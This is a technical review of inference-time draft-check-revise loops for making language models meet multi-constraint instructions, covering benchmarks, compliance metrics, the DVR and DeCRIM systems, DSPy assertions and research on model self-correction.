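# Improving instruction compliance at inference time with external checks and revision

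## Instructions with several constraints and how compliance is measured

Instruction compliance is the degree to which a language model's response meets the requirements in a user's request. A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, each based on the text so far. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed afterwards. Inference means running the trained model to get an answer, and the prompt is the text a person supplies. A prompt may include few-shot examples, which are sample requests with good responses that steer the answer without changing the weights.

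A constraint is a single requirement that a response either meets or fails, such as "no hashtags" or "fewer than five sentences". A complex instruction contains several constraints. Ferraz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Self-Correction with DECRIM*, estimated that about 30% of real requests to AI assistants include constraints. One user in their data wanted a Twitter post that promotes AI, makes fun of humanity in a funny and mean tone, has a holiday theme and contains no hashtags. GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo and the small open model Mistral 7B all included hashtags, with GPT-4-Turbo using "#NoTagNeeded".

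### Revising the answer instead of retraining the model

One way to raise compliance is a loop in which the model drafts an answer, a verifier outside the drafting step checks it, and the model revises the draft based on what failed. The verifier can be a few lines of code, a classifier (a model trained to sort texts into categories) or another language model. One cycle of checking and revising is called a round. The loop runs at inference, so it works on commercial models whose weights customers cannot change, and a company that changes its house style can update the check instead of retraining the model. This avoids the expense of training, though the extra computing on every answer offsets some of the savings.

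Retraining does improve compliance. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, trained a model with 8 billion weights by rewarding it whenever code confirmed that a response met its constraints. Its score on IFEval, a standard test described below, rose from 81.1% to 92.2%. Each run took about a day on eight processors, which is modest. However, the same model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Wei, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, found that after training on constraints, their model was less likely to reach a correct answer to competition maths problems, even with 32 attempts at each. They ran each training configuration only once, so the size of that effect is uncertain.

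### What code can check and what needs judgement

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) bases its test on "verifiable instructions", which are requirements that a simple program can check. Length limits, required keywords and output formats qualify. "Write with a funny tone" does not, because there is no fixed standard for it. The Twitter request includes both kinds of requirement, since a program can search the post for a hashtag, but whether the joke is mean enough is a matter of opinion.

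A program can misjudge even a checkable constraint. Zhou and colleagues give the case of an email that must end with "P.S. I do like the cake". If the model puts that sentence in bold, the formatting symbols prevent a plain text match, and the program fails a response that most people would accept. They therefore report a strict score and a loose one. Loose scoring also tries versions of the response without bold or italic marks, without its first line or without its last line, and accepts the response if any version passes. This can pass responses that should fail, since deleting an opening line can bring an overlong answer under its word limit. For GPT-4 in November 2023, the share of fully compliant responses was 76.9% under strict scoring and 79.3% under loose scoring.

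A person or a model has to judge tone, relevance and style, and both are less consistent than code. When two groups of crowd workers labelled the same responses for Ferraz and colleagues, their agreement was 0.44 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Model judges can also be too lenient. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o judge constraints that code could also check. With five constraints per prompt, 57.4% of responses were fully compliant according to code and 81.5% according to GPT-4o, and the gap widened as the number of constraints grew. Compliance rates from a model judge are therefore not comparable with those from code.

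### Four test sets

Most measurements of checking and revising use one of four collections of instructions.

| | IFEval | IFBench | ComplexInstruct | RealInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2023 | 2025 | 2024 | 2024 |
| Test instructions | 541 | 300 | 6,000 | 302 |
| Constraint types | 25 | 58 | 21 | 22 broad groups |
| Constraints per instruction | 1 to 3 | 1 or 2 | 1 to 6 | 3.5 on average |
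| Source of the constraints | researchers | researchers and other users of language models | researchers | users' own requests |
| Usual verifier | code | code | code | GPT-4-Turbo |

To make IFEval, Zhou and colleagues attached randomly chosen constraints to simple requests, used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the wording, and then edited the prompts by hand. Many papers still use the set. For example, *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*, a training paper from August 2026, reports results on IFEval and IFBench, and uses a model-judged test only for instructions that code cannot check.

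However, IFEval has become easy. Pyatkin and colleagues noted that by 2025 many leading models scored above 80%, including some with only 2 billion weights. They suspected overfitting, meaning that models had become good at IFEval's 25 constraint types without becoming good at constraints in general. To test this, they built IFBench, which adds constraints of 58 types not found in IFEval, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of declarative to interrogative sentences, to requests from real chats. Claude 4 Sonnet, then a leading model, scored below 50%. One version of IFBench gives the model an existing answer and asks it to rewrite the answer to meet a new constraint, which is similar to the revision half of the loop.

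ComplexInstruct and RealInstruct were each introduced alongside a revision system. In *Divide-Verify-Refine*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2024) introduced ComplexInstruct and DVR, a system that matches each constraint to a checking tool. The dataset has 1,000 instructions for each number of constraints from one to six. The researchers removed words such as "paragraph" from the underlying requests because they imply a length limit. All 21 constraint types also appear in IFEval, so ComplexInstruct is harder because it combines more constraints per instruction, and it cannot show whether a method handles unfamiliar types.

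Ferraz and colleagues created RealInstruct, and their system DeCRIM uses a language model to judge each constraint. To build RealInstruct, they took the opening messages of publicly shared chatbot conversations, removed those that were about code or not in English, and had GPT-4 split each remaining request into a task and its constraints. People then checked the test set, which has 1,055 constraints.

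Only 6.3% of the constraints in RealInstruct overlap with IFEval's 25 types, and 11 of the 25 never occur in RealInstruct. Success on IFEval or ComplexInstruct is therefore evidence about only a small part of what people ask for. Code can check more than 6.3% of real constraints, since a hashtag ban, for example, is easy to program but isn't among IFEval's types. RealInstruct is also limited because it contains only 302 instructions and uses a model to judge compliance.

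### Scoring whole instructions and single constraints

The main measure is the instruction satisfaction rate (ISR), the share of instructions for which the response meets every constraint. Zhang and colleagues write it as

ISR = (1/N) Σᵢ Πⱼ cᵢⱼ

Here N is the number of instructions, and cᵢⱼ is 1 if the response to instruction i meets its constraint j and 0 if it does not. The product Π runs over all the constraints of one instruction, so a single failure turns it to 0. The sum Σ then counts the instructions with no failure. Accuracy per constraint drops the product and counts constraints instead:

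accuracy per constraint = (constraints met) / (all constraints)

Suppose a model answers ten instructions with five constraints each and fails ten of the fifty constraints, for an accuracy per constraint of 80%. The ISR, the share of instructions satisfied in full, is 0% if each response contains one failure, but 80% if two responses fail every constraint and the other eight fail none. The ISR is usually what matters to a user, because a contract clause with the right wording but the wrong length still needs revision. Accuracy per constraint better shows partial progress. On RealInstruct, Ferraz and colleagues found that GPT-4 met 91.9% of constraints but satisfied only 78.8% of instructions in full.

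Papers use similar names for different metrics. IFEval uses "instruction" for what this report calls a constraint, so its "prompt-level accuracy" is the instruction satisfaction rate and its "inst-level accuracy" is accuracy per constraint. In the RealInstruct paper, "instruction-level accuracy" means the instruction satisfaction rate.

### From one constraint to six

The simplest way to predict how the ISR falls as constraints are added is to assume that each constraint keeps the success rate it has alone, and that failing one makes failing another neither more nor less likely. The rates then multiply. Zhang and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, on ComplexInstruct, with five examples in the prompt and no revision. The model satisfied 90.5% of instructions with one constraint. Under the independence assumption, the rate for six constraints would be 0.905⁶, or about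 55%, but the measured rate was 25.3%.

| Constraints | ISR predicted from 90.5% | ISR measured | Success rate per constraint that would explain the measured ISR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.5% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| 2 | 81.9% | 76.6% | 87.5% |
| 3 | 74.1% | 62.5% | 85.5% |
| 4 | 67.1% | 50.1% | 84.1% |
| 5 | 60.7% | 35.6% | 81.3% |
| 6 | 54.9% | 25.3% | 79.5% |

With 1,000 instructions per level, chance could account for a difference of a point or two, but not thirty. The last column suggests that each constraint becomes harder to meet when others are present, and a drop from 90.5% to 79.5% in how often each is met would be enough to produce the whole shortfall. The measurements do not prove this, because some combinations may conflict, or the longer instructions may contain a larger share of difficult constraint types. Difficulty varies a good deal by type, as the same model met 97.0% of bans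 on commas but only 68.6% of length constraints.

The shortfall in the table also depends on the set-up. Without few-shot examples, Llama-3.1-8B satisfied 62.5% of one-constraint instructions and 6.3% of six-constraint ones. If it satisfied each constraint independently at the one-constraint rate, it would satisfy 6.0% of six-constraint instructions. The same calculation comes within about a percentage point of the measured rate at every level in between.

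Harada and colleagues tested the calculation on six models from 2024, using constraints chosen to be compatible. When they multiplied the success rates of constraints measured alone, the predicted ISR differed from the real one by an average of 21 percentage points at five constraints and 34 at ten. When they instead used each constraint's success rate with the others present, the average error fell to 4 and 2 points. Multiplication was sound, but the rates measured alone were too high. In the most extreme case, from the programming tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept lines of code under a maximum length 97% of the time when that was the only style rule and 2% of the time when there were five others.

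Newer models show the same decline. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 Opus, on instructions with one to twelve constraints checked by code. Averaged over the models, the success rate per constraint followed 72.0% × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹ for k constraints, so each added constraint reduced the rate by about 8% of its current value. The constraints in long instructions were not detectably harder, when given alone, than those in short ones, which is evidence against the decline being merely due to harder types of constraint. Within a given model, failures on two constraints were nearly uncorrelated. The main exceptions were pairs that depend on the same feature of the text, such as two constraints that both fail when the number of sentences is wrong.

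Multiplying those averages doesn't reliably predict how often a response meets every constraint. With eight constraints, the average success rate per constraint was 40.7%. Multiplying would predict that less than 0.1% of responses meet all eight (0.407⁸), but 5.7% did. Pooling strong and weak models would produce such a gap, because a few strong models can account for most of the complete successes.

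Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, give conflict a larger role. They tested 231 pairs of constraints and set aside 15 that are logically impossible, such as valid JSON (a strict data format) with headers in markdown (a notation for formatting text). About 12% of the remaining pairs failed together significantly more often than the constraints' separate failure rates predict, although their confidence interval, 4.6% to 11.6%, suggests that the true share is a little lower. In one response to eight constraints, GPT-5-mini produced valid JSON and thereby broke four others, including a required section header and an all-lowercase rule.

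Anand and Chattaraj disagree with Vasileva partly because they chose their constraints differently. Vasileva screened out incompatible combinations beforehand, while Anand and Chattaraj drew their longer lists at random because nobody screens real prompts either. A revision loop can fix a response that misses one of six compatible constraints, but no number of rounds will satisfy incompatible ones, such as a markdown header in valid JSON.

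## The loop step by step: draft, check, revise

DVR shows the mechanics of a revision loop most clearly, because Zhang and colleagues published it as a complete algorithm. In plain pseudocode, it handles one instruction as follows:

```
write a draft R
list the constraints in the instruction
for each constraint:
    choose a tool and fill in its settings
attempts left = 5
while attempts left > 0:
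    attempts left = attempts left - 1
    run every tool on R
    if every tool passes: return R
    pick one failed constraint c
    fetch past revisions that fixed the same type of constraint
    ask the model for a new version R2 that fixes c
    if the tool for c passes R2:
        store this revision as a future example
        R = R2
        attempts left = 5
return R
```

The model that writes the draft also splits the instruction into separate constraints, picks a tool for each from a set of 21, and fills in the tool's settings, such as the number of bullet points to expect. Each tool returns "true" if the response meets the constraint. Otherwise, it returns a message that identifies the error and suggests a change.

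When an attempt fails, DVR discards the new text and returns to the last accepted response. The next prompt doesn't include the discarded attempt, so the model gets almost the same request again, and any difference in the result comes from chance. Zhang and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words, to 0.8, and DVR draws the examples for the prompt at random. With a temperature of zero and fixed examples, all five attempts would probably be the same.

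The counter stops DVR only after five failed attempts in a row, so a draft with three unmet constraints could take 15 revisions if each repair came on the fifth try and none of them broke anything else. This complicates the comparison with other methods, which also had five trials. Resampling, which means drawing fresh responses and keeping one that passes, stopped after five responses, while DVR could continue. In practice, DVR took only slightly longer, averaging 33.9 seconds per instruction against 32.3 for resampling on 20 instructions with six constraints each, using Mistral-7B.

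The pseudocode doesn't specify which failed constraint to pick. The choice matters when the model can't satisfy one of them, because all constraints share the same counter. If DVR always picked the first failure on its list, five failed attempts at that constraint would end the loop before it tried the second. The instruction satisfaction rate would be no worse, but accuracy per constraint would be lower.

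### What the revision prompt contains

DVR's revision prompt opens with a general request to modify a response according to an analysis of it. The rest consists of:

- worked examples, which are up to eight past revisions for the same type of constraint, or five fixed examples if DVR has none in store
- the original instruction in full
- the current response
- the one constraint that DVR has picked
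- the tool's message, under the label "Analysis".

The prompt ends with an empty heading for the modified response. One worked example covers a ban on commas. Its analysis counts the commas in the text, lists the words on either side of each, and ends with a request to remove them all.

The prompt includes the full instruction, and so the other constraints, but it doesn't mark which of them the response already meets. If the model is shortening a text, for example, the prompt doesn't flag the sentence that contains the only use of a required keyword.

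### A worked example: from six sentences to four

Zhang and colleagues print one revision in full. The task is to write a text about music under six constraints, including a limit of fewer than five sentences. The draft has six sentences. The tool's message reads "The response contains 6 sentences, which is 2 more than allowed", followed by a request to remove at least two.

The model deleted one sentence and merged two others. It dropped the last sentence, which was about emerging artists and contained the placeholder "[another name]". It then used "and" to join a sentence about a musician's eclectic beats to the next one, about the platforms that carry his music. That left four sentences, so the sentence counter passed the new version. A count by hand shows what happened to the other five constraints:

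| Constraint | Draft | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 sentences | 6 (fails) | 4 |
| At least 3 placeholders in square brackets | 4 | 3 |
| The keyword "artists" | 2 uses | 1 use |
| At least 1 highlighted key point | 1 | 1 |
| At least 23 words | 89 | 78 |
| The letter "e" at least 4 times | about 60 | about 50 |

The revision barely meets all six constraints. The cut removed one of the four placeholders, leaving exactly the three that the instruction requires. It also removed one of the two uses of the keyword.

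A more obvious way to cut two sentences would have been to delete the last two. That would have left only one placeholder, because the sentence about platforms contains "[address]" and "[website]". The sentence counter would have passed that version too.

### Which revisions DVR keeps

DVR keeps a revision if it now meets the constraint DVR picked, even if it now violates another. It would therefore have kept the four-sentence text with one placeholder and stored it as an example for later revisions. DVR runs every tool again at the start of the next pass, so it would then have found two placeholders missing and requested a second revision. If the model had added them in a new sentence, the text would have had five sentences, one too many. DVR would have kept that version too, because it would have passed the placeholder check.

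The published revision shows that the sentence limit and the placeholder rule are compatible, so a later attempt would probably meet both. The number of revisions needed depends on how often fixing a violation of one constraint breaks the other. If this happens with probability b, and the model never fails five times in a row, DVR accepts 1/(1 − b) revisions on average before both constraints hold. That is two revisions when b is 50% and ten when it is 90%.

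When the constraints contradict each other, b is 100% and the loop never ends. DVR has one tool that checks for text entirely in capital letters and another that checks for text entirely in lowercase. Given an instruction that demands both, and a draft in lowercase, it would proceed like this:

| Step | Constraint picked | Capitals | Lowercase | Constraints met | Attempts left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
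| Draft | none | fails | passes | 1 | 5 |
| Revision 1 | capitals | passes | fails | 1 | 5 |
| Revision 2 | lowercase | fails | passes | 1 | 5 |
| Revision 3 | capitals | passes | fails | 1 | 5 |

Every revision succeeds at its own task, every success resets the counter to five, and the pseudocode has no other limit. An application that used the algorithm as published could therefore run up a large bill on a single contradictory request. The experiments on ComplexInstruct could not expose this flaw because Zhang and colleagues built the dataset without conflicting constraints. They do list DVR's assumption that constraints are independent as a limitation.

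### An acceptance rule that guarantees an end

The remedy is to compare totals. Let m(R) be the number of constraints that the tools pass for response R. The loop accepts a new version R2 only if

m(R2) > m(R)

The number of constraints met cannot exceed k, the number in the instruction. If the draft meets m₀ constraints and the loop allows five attempts for each increase, it makes at most 5 × (k − m₀) revisions. A draft that meets four of six constraints is therefore revised at most ten times.

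With the contradictory instruction, the first revision leaves the total at one, so the loop rejects it. After five rejections, the loop stops and returns the draft. In the music example, the draft meets five of the six constraints. The loop would reject the version with one placeholder because it also meets five, and accept the published revision because it meets all six.

The stricter rule requires running every tool on every new version, not just the tool for the chosen constraint. This takes almost no extra compute when the tools are short programs. If the verifier is a language model that judges one constraint at a time, checking a revision against six constraints takes six calls instead of one.

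A cap on the total number of calls is still worthwhile, since a draft that fails all six constraints could take 30 revisions under the stricter rule, and someone may be waiting for the answer. *Position* (2026), which argues for combining neural networks with symbolic checkers, describes a loop that takes such a cap as an input and does not extend it after a successful repair.

A loop that accepts a revision only when the total improves will reject one that fixes one violation but introduces another. For example, shortening an overlong text may delete a required keyword, which leaves the total unchanged, even though the keyword would be easy to put back. The loop can accept ties as well as improvements, as long as it caps the total number of calls and returns the best version it has found. A plain count also gives every constraint the same weight. In a contract, a missing liability clause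 is worse than ten surplus words, so a developer might want to weight some constraints more heavily.

### DeCRIM reports every failure at once

DeCRIM also begins with a draft, for which Ferraz and colleagues remind the model to follow all the constraints. The model then lists the constraints, and a critic, a language model used as a verifier, judges the response against each one. If the critic finds no failure, DeCRIM returns the draft. Revision was necessary for only about a quarter of instructions.

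When the critic finds failures, DeCRIM reports them all in one message that gives the number of unmet constraints and quotes each one. If a Twitter post was supposed to avoid hashtags and have a holiday theme but did neither, the message would quote both constraints. The model receives this message with the instruction and its previous response, but without any examples. The cycle continues until the critic finds no failures or the system has completed ten rounds.

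| | DVR | DeCRIM |
|---|---|---|
| Failures reported per revision | one | all |
| Content of the feedback | the error and a suggested change | the wording of each unmet constraint |
| Examples in the prompt | up to eight | none |
| When the new version replaces the old | if the chosen constraint passes | always |
| Limit | five failed attempts in a row | ten rounds in total |

DeCRIM stops after at most ten rounds, even when instructions are contradictory. It has no acceptance test, so a new response replaces the old one even if it meets fewer constraints. The next round may fix this, but if there isn't one, the user gets the last version, which may not be the best.

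Fixing one constraint at a time gives the model a narrow task and makes it easy to supply matching examples, but it takes at least one call per failure. With a joint report of all the failures, the model can fix several in one call. If three constraints are unmet, each has a 60% chance of repair whenever the prompt mentions it, and no repair breaks anything, then fixing them one at a time takes 3 ÷ 0.6 = 5 calls on average. With joint reports, it takes an average of about 2.5 calls until all three are fixed. Joint reporting would lose this advantage only if dealing with three problems at once cut the chance of repairing each from 60% to about a third.

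Another reason to report failures together is that constraints can depend on each other. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a response that must have four bullet points of two sentences each. If the draft has three bullet points of three sentences each, a model told only that the number of bullet points is wrong may add a fourth with three sentences. With both failures in the prompt, the model can plan the whole layout.

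Neither team compared the two approaches using the same model and checks. Their published scores aren't directly comparable either, because the systems also differ in their verifiers, feedback and examples. When a response fails several constraints, a reasonable starting point is to report every failure with its detailed message and list the constraints the response already meets, so that the model can keep meeting them.

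Joint reporting doesn't prevent repairs from interfering with each other. In *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reran DeCRIM with GPT-4o and a limit of six rounds. On IFEval, the average share of constraints met rose from 78.9% to 86.2%. DeCRIM needed an average of 3.85 responses per instruction, counting the draft, and reconciled 68.4% of directly opposed constraints. On ComplexBench, a harder test, it needed 4.20 responses and reconciled 54.2%. They attribute the remaining failures to repairs that break a constraint the response had already met, and say DVR has the same problem.

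That explanation is plausible, but neither figure measures how many constraints the revisions broke. The results are also inconsistent. Zhao and colleagues report that DeCRIM satisfied 87.5% of IFEval instructions in full but met an average of 86.2% of constraints. Because every constraint in IFEval either passes or fails, the share of instructions satisfied in full cannot be higher than the average share of constraints met.

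Their own method tries to prevent such conflicts before the model writes the draft. It looks for constraints that interfere with each other and adds an instruction that reconciles them. For a text that must be both comprehensive and under 200 words, the added instruction might be to put key details in bullet points. On IFEval, GPT-4o with this method needed an average of only 1.15 responses and met 88.7% of constraints. However, the method first generates 11 sample outputs to estimate which constraints interfere, so this average understates the work involved.

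### The loop in software

Programmers could build this kind of loop into applications before either DVR or DeCRIM appeared. *DSPy Assertions* (Singhvi, Shetty and colleagues, 2023) added two commands, Assert and Suggest, to DSPy, a framework for writing programs that make several calls to language models. Each command takes a condition and an error message. The condition can be ordinary code, such as a search for hashtags, or another call to a language model, such as one to judge whether a tweet is engaging.

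If the condition is false, DSPy reruns the step that produced the text, adding the failed attempts and their error messages to the prompt. DVR, by contrast, leaves discarded attempts out of the prompt. Each check has its own retry limit, and its count resets to zero once the condition holds. When the retries run out, Assert stops the program with an error, while Suggest logs a warning and lets the program continue. Assert suits output that the next program must be able to read, such as JSON, and Suggest suits style preferences.

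Singhvi and colleagues tested Suggest with GPT-3.5-Turbo on 500 questions. In one task, the model had to write quiz answer choices in JSON. Retries raised the share of valid JSON outputs from 37.6% to 98.8%. The prompt stated the rules in both cases, so the retries did not benefit from extra information about the task. When the researchers removed the rules from the prompt, retries raised the share from 2.8% to 93.4%, which means that the error messages alone could convey most of the format requirement. The experiment did not include retries without an error message, so it can't separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of extra attempts.

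A second task, writing a tweet that answers a question, had five checks in sequence:

| Requirement | Without retries | With retries |
|---|---|---|
| No hashtags | 19.8% | 67.6% |
| At most 280 characters | 99.6% | 96.6% |
| Contains the correct answer | 46.0% | 41.0% |
| Engaging, according to a language model | 32.2% | 36.4% |
| Faithful to the source text, according to a language model | 79.0% | 70.4% |

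Compliance with the hashtag ban more than tripled, but three of the other four rates fell. The drop in faithfulness is hard to explain by chance with 500 questions, and the same three rates also fell on a separate set of 300. A developer who monitored only the hashtag check would have missed these declines. The overall quality score, which combines all five requirements, rose only from 30.5% to 30.6%. Singhvi and colleagues attribute this to "conflicting suggestions", meaning that a retry for one check can undo the effect of another.

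*Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) describes a simple travel agent program that applies the same loop to a newer model, GPT-4.1. The program asks for a travel plan with three constraints. The first plan violated the dietary constraint, so the program returned the verifier's findings to GPT-4.1, which changed the dish, and the plan passed after one round. Replacing a dish can leave the rest of the plan unchanged, but a word limit applies to the whole text. When GPT-4.1 badly missed a word limit in another test, it approached the target gradually, editing sentences from round to round.

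## Why the verdict comes from outside the model

In the simplest revision loop, called intrinsic self-correction, the model writes a draft, looks for faults in it and revises it, without tools, a second model or any new information. If this worked, it would cover every kind of constraint, including those that code cannot check, and most of DVR's components would be unnecessary. It assumes that recognising an error is easier than avoiding it, and researchers have disagreed since 2023 about when that assumption holds.

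### Early gains and what explained them

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had a single model write an answer, then give feedback on it and revise it for up to four rounds. They tested GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on seven tasks. One task, which was close to instruction compliance, was to write a text that used 20 to 30 given concepts. GPT-4's coverage of the concepts rose from 15% to 45%, and ChatGPT's from 44% to 67%.

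However, the method barely improved ChatGPT's accuracy on school maths problems, which was 74.8% without self-correction and 75.0% with it. About a quarter of its answers were wrong, but its feedback was "everything looks good" 94% of the time. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, accuracy rose by more than five points.

Madaan and colleagues also read 35 failed revisions from the maths and code tasks. In 61% of them the feedback suggested an unsuitable fix, and in 33% it misidentified where the error was. The model failed to carry out good feedback in only 6%, or about two cases.

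Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, questioned whether the reported gains from self-correction were real. Some earlier experiments had used the correct answer to decide when to stop, so the model could not change a right answer to a wrong one. GPT-3.5's score on a multiple-choice common-sense test rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with this stopping rule, but fell to 38.1% after one round of self-correction without it. The wrong options often look plausible, and asking the model to find problems can push it towards one of them.

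Two rounds of self-correction lowered GPT-4's score on maths problems from 95.5% to 89.0%. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on only 200 problems, so chance may explain part of the drop. But none of the four models they tested improved on either the maths or the common-sense questions, and three other feedback prompts didn't help GPT-4-Turbo.

Huang and colleagues also re-examined the task of using all the given concepts. The original prompt for the draft did not clearly ask for every concept, while the feedback step asked the model to identify the missing ones. In that setup, self-correction raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's coverage from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they stated the requirement in the first prompt, the draft alone covered 81.8% of the concepts, and self-correction reduced this to 75.1%. The original gain seems to have come from clearer instructions in the feedback step. A fair test of any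 revision loop therefore has to state every constraint before the model writes its draft, as both DVR and DeCRIM do.

In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied similar standards to the wider literature, setting aside experiments that relied on knowing the correct answers or began with needlessly weak prompts. Among the rest, they found no major study in which a model reliably improved its answers to general tasks when prompted to give itself feedback. Self-correction did work with reliable outside feedback, and after training on large sets of feedback, often more than 100,000 examples. It could also work without either if checking an answer was much easier than producing one.

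Kamoi and colleagues included simple constraints in that last group. If a sentence must contain five given words, anyone can check for them. On this view, instruction compliance should be one of the best uses of intrinsic self-correction.

They also recommended comparing revision with other uses of the same amount of computing. Huang and colleagues had found that, with nine responses per maths problem, copies of GPT-3.5 scored 83.0% when they debated their answers, while a majority vote over independent responses scored 88.2%.

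### Easy for code, hard for a small model

A constraint that a program can check easily can still be hard for a language model to check. Zhang and colleagues asked three small models whether a given response met a given constraint. Mistral-7B was right 53.1% of the time, Llama-3.1-8B 55.7% and Llama-3-8B 56.8%. The researchers describe these results as similar to random guessing, which is accurate if about half of the responses met their constraints. If more than 57% did, answering yes every time would have been more accurate than any of the three models.

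The main experiment on ComplexInstruct shows how poor judgement reduces compliance. It compared DVR with several methods, including Reflexion, in which the model comments on its own response and then revises it, and universal self-consistency, in which the model writes several responses and picks the one most consistent with the others. In resampling, the tools pick the response instead. The table gives the instruction satisfaction rate for instructions with six constraints.

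| | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single response | 6.3% | 20.4% | 25.3% | 35.9% |
| Reflexion | 5.8% | 20.9% | 25.7% | 36.1% |
| Several responses, model picks | 5.8% | 20.6% | 25.8% | 36.3% |
| Several responses, tools pick | 6.8% | 31.0% | 36.3% | 50.7% |

Reflexion changed the rate by no more than half a point for any model, a difference that chance could easily produce with 1,000 instructions. The 70B model gained no more from it than the 8B models did. On IFEval, Mistral-7B scored 47.1% with Reflexion and 47.3% with a single response.

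The last two rows are useful because their methods only select a response, without revising it. The Llama models gained 11 to 15 points when tools picked the response and less than one point when the model did. They were already producing compliant responses but could not pick them out. The comparison isn't perfect, because the model selected for consistency rather than compliance. Mistral-7B gained little even with the tools, probably because so few of its responses met all six constraints.

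### RefineBench: revision with and without feedback

These were mostly small models from 2024. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models, including the leading ones of 2025, on 1,000 problems from 11 fields. The problems include essay questions from South Korean universities, law questions from the California bar exam, and advanced maths. Each problem has a checklist of yes-or-no questions about the answer, with an average of 9.9 questions per checklist. Six experts with doctorates reviewed 854 of the checklist questions and judged 96.1% to be appropriate.

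Each model had five turns for a first answer and up to four revisions. GPT-4.1 judged every answer against the checklist, and an answer passed only if it satisfied every item. In one condition, the model received no feedback and decided when to stop. In another, feedback after each turn identified the items it had failed. For two models, Lee and colleagues added a condition that showed the whole checklist after the first answer, but not which items the answer had failed. The table gives the share of answers that passed, with the last three columns measured at the fifth turn.

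| | First answer | No feedback | Whole checklist, no verdicts | Failed items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 75.8% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | not tested | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | not tested | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | not tested | 91.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.7% | 4.6% | 48.2% | 69.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | not tested | 30.1% |

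Without feedback, 20 of the 34 models ended with a lower score than they started with. The largest overall gain was 2.6 points, for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Models typically stopped revising after three or four turns, even though most of their answers still failed. Some models gained more in particular fields, such as law, where Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0.

The contrast between 20.8% and 98.4% for Claude Opus 4.1 exaggerates the value of a verdict. The original questions did not include the checklists, so a model working alone lacked the grading criteria as well as the verdicts. The researchers also derived most of the checklists from reference answers, so an item could reveal part of the solution. Huang and colleagues found the same problem in the concept-coverage task, where the later prompts contained information that the first one lacked.

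For instruction compliance, the condition with the whole checklist is more relevant, because a user's instruction normally states its constraints. Access to the checklist accounted for 44.5 points of Gemini 2.5 Pro's improvement over working alone, and being told which items it had failed added another 18.9. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 43.6 and 21.5. Even with the checklist, both models missed many faults that they could fix once these were pointed out. The gains of 19 to 22 points may slightly overstate the benefit of outside feedback, since GPT-4.1 both identified the failed items and scored the final answers. A model could therefore gain points by following GPT-4.1's mistaken judgements as well as its correct ones.

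Lee and colleagues also tried giving models feedback on only half of the checklist. Models handled those items well but continued to struggle with the rest. If a developer has tools to check only half of the constraints in an instruction, the loop will probably leave most violations of the other half uncorrected.

### Newer models that check their own work

Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, often check a solution before presenting it. Lee and colleagues found many such checks in DeepSeek-R1's working for its first answer. In later turns, the working was 69.7% shorter and mostly confirmed what the model had already written. A second turn may add little because the model has already caught the errors it could find, so a small gain doesn't show that it never catches its own errors.

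*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for intrinsic self-correction. One test was SAT, a logic problem in which the model must set each variable to true or false so that every clause of a formula holds. A clause might require that A is true or B is false. A single unmet clause makes the whole answer wrong, just as a single unmet requirement does under the instruction satisfaction rate. The researchers only asked each model to revisit the question and its first answer.

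With self-correction, Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and Mistral Large's rose from 34.6% to 65.0%. Across the five models tested, self-correction removed an average of about two-thirds of the errors. No correct answers became wrong for Claude Haiku 4.5, and at most 2.1% of all problems went from right to wrong for any model. On a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, by contrast, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong.

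These results support the view of Kamoi and colleagues that self-correction can work when checking is easy. A model that couldn't tell good solutions from bad ones would have spoiled more of the good ones. However, Stav and colleagues did not compare a second look with a fresh attempt, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation. They also did not test writing tasks, whose constraints can be harder for a model to check than logical clauses. A clause involves only a few variables, but a word limit requires an accurate count over the whole text.

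Models are not yet reliable judges of their own work. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, found that almost all new systems for revising answers instead base their criticism on an outside signal, such as the result of running code.

### Training a model to draft, review and revise

If models are poor at reviewing their drafts, training might help. Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, tried this with Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model. They asked it to write a draft in its reasoning, review the draft against the constraint, and revise it if necessary. The model never completed this procedure before training, but did so in 92% of responses afterwards.

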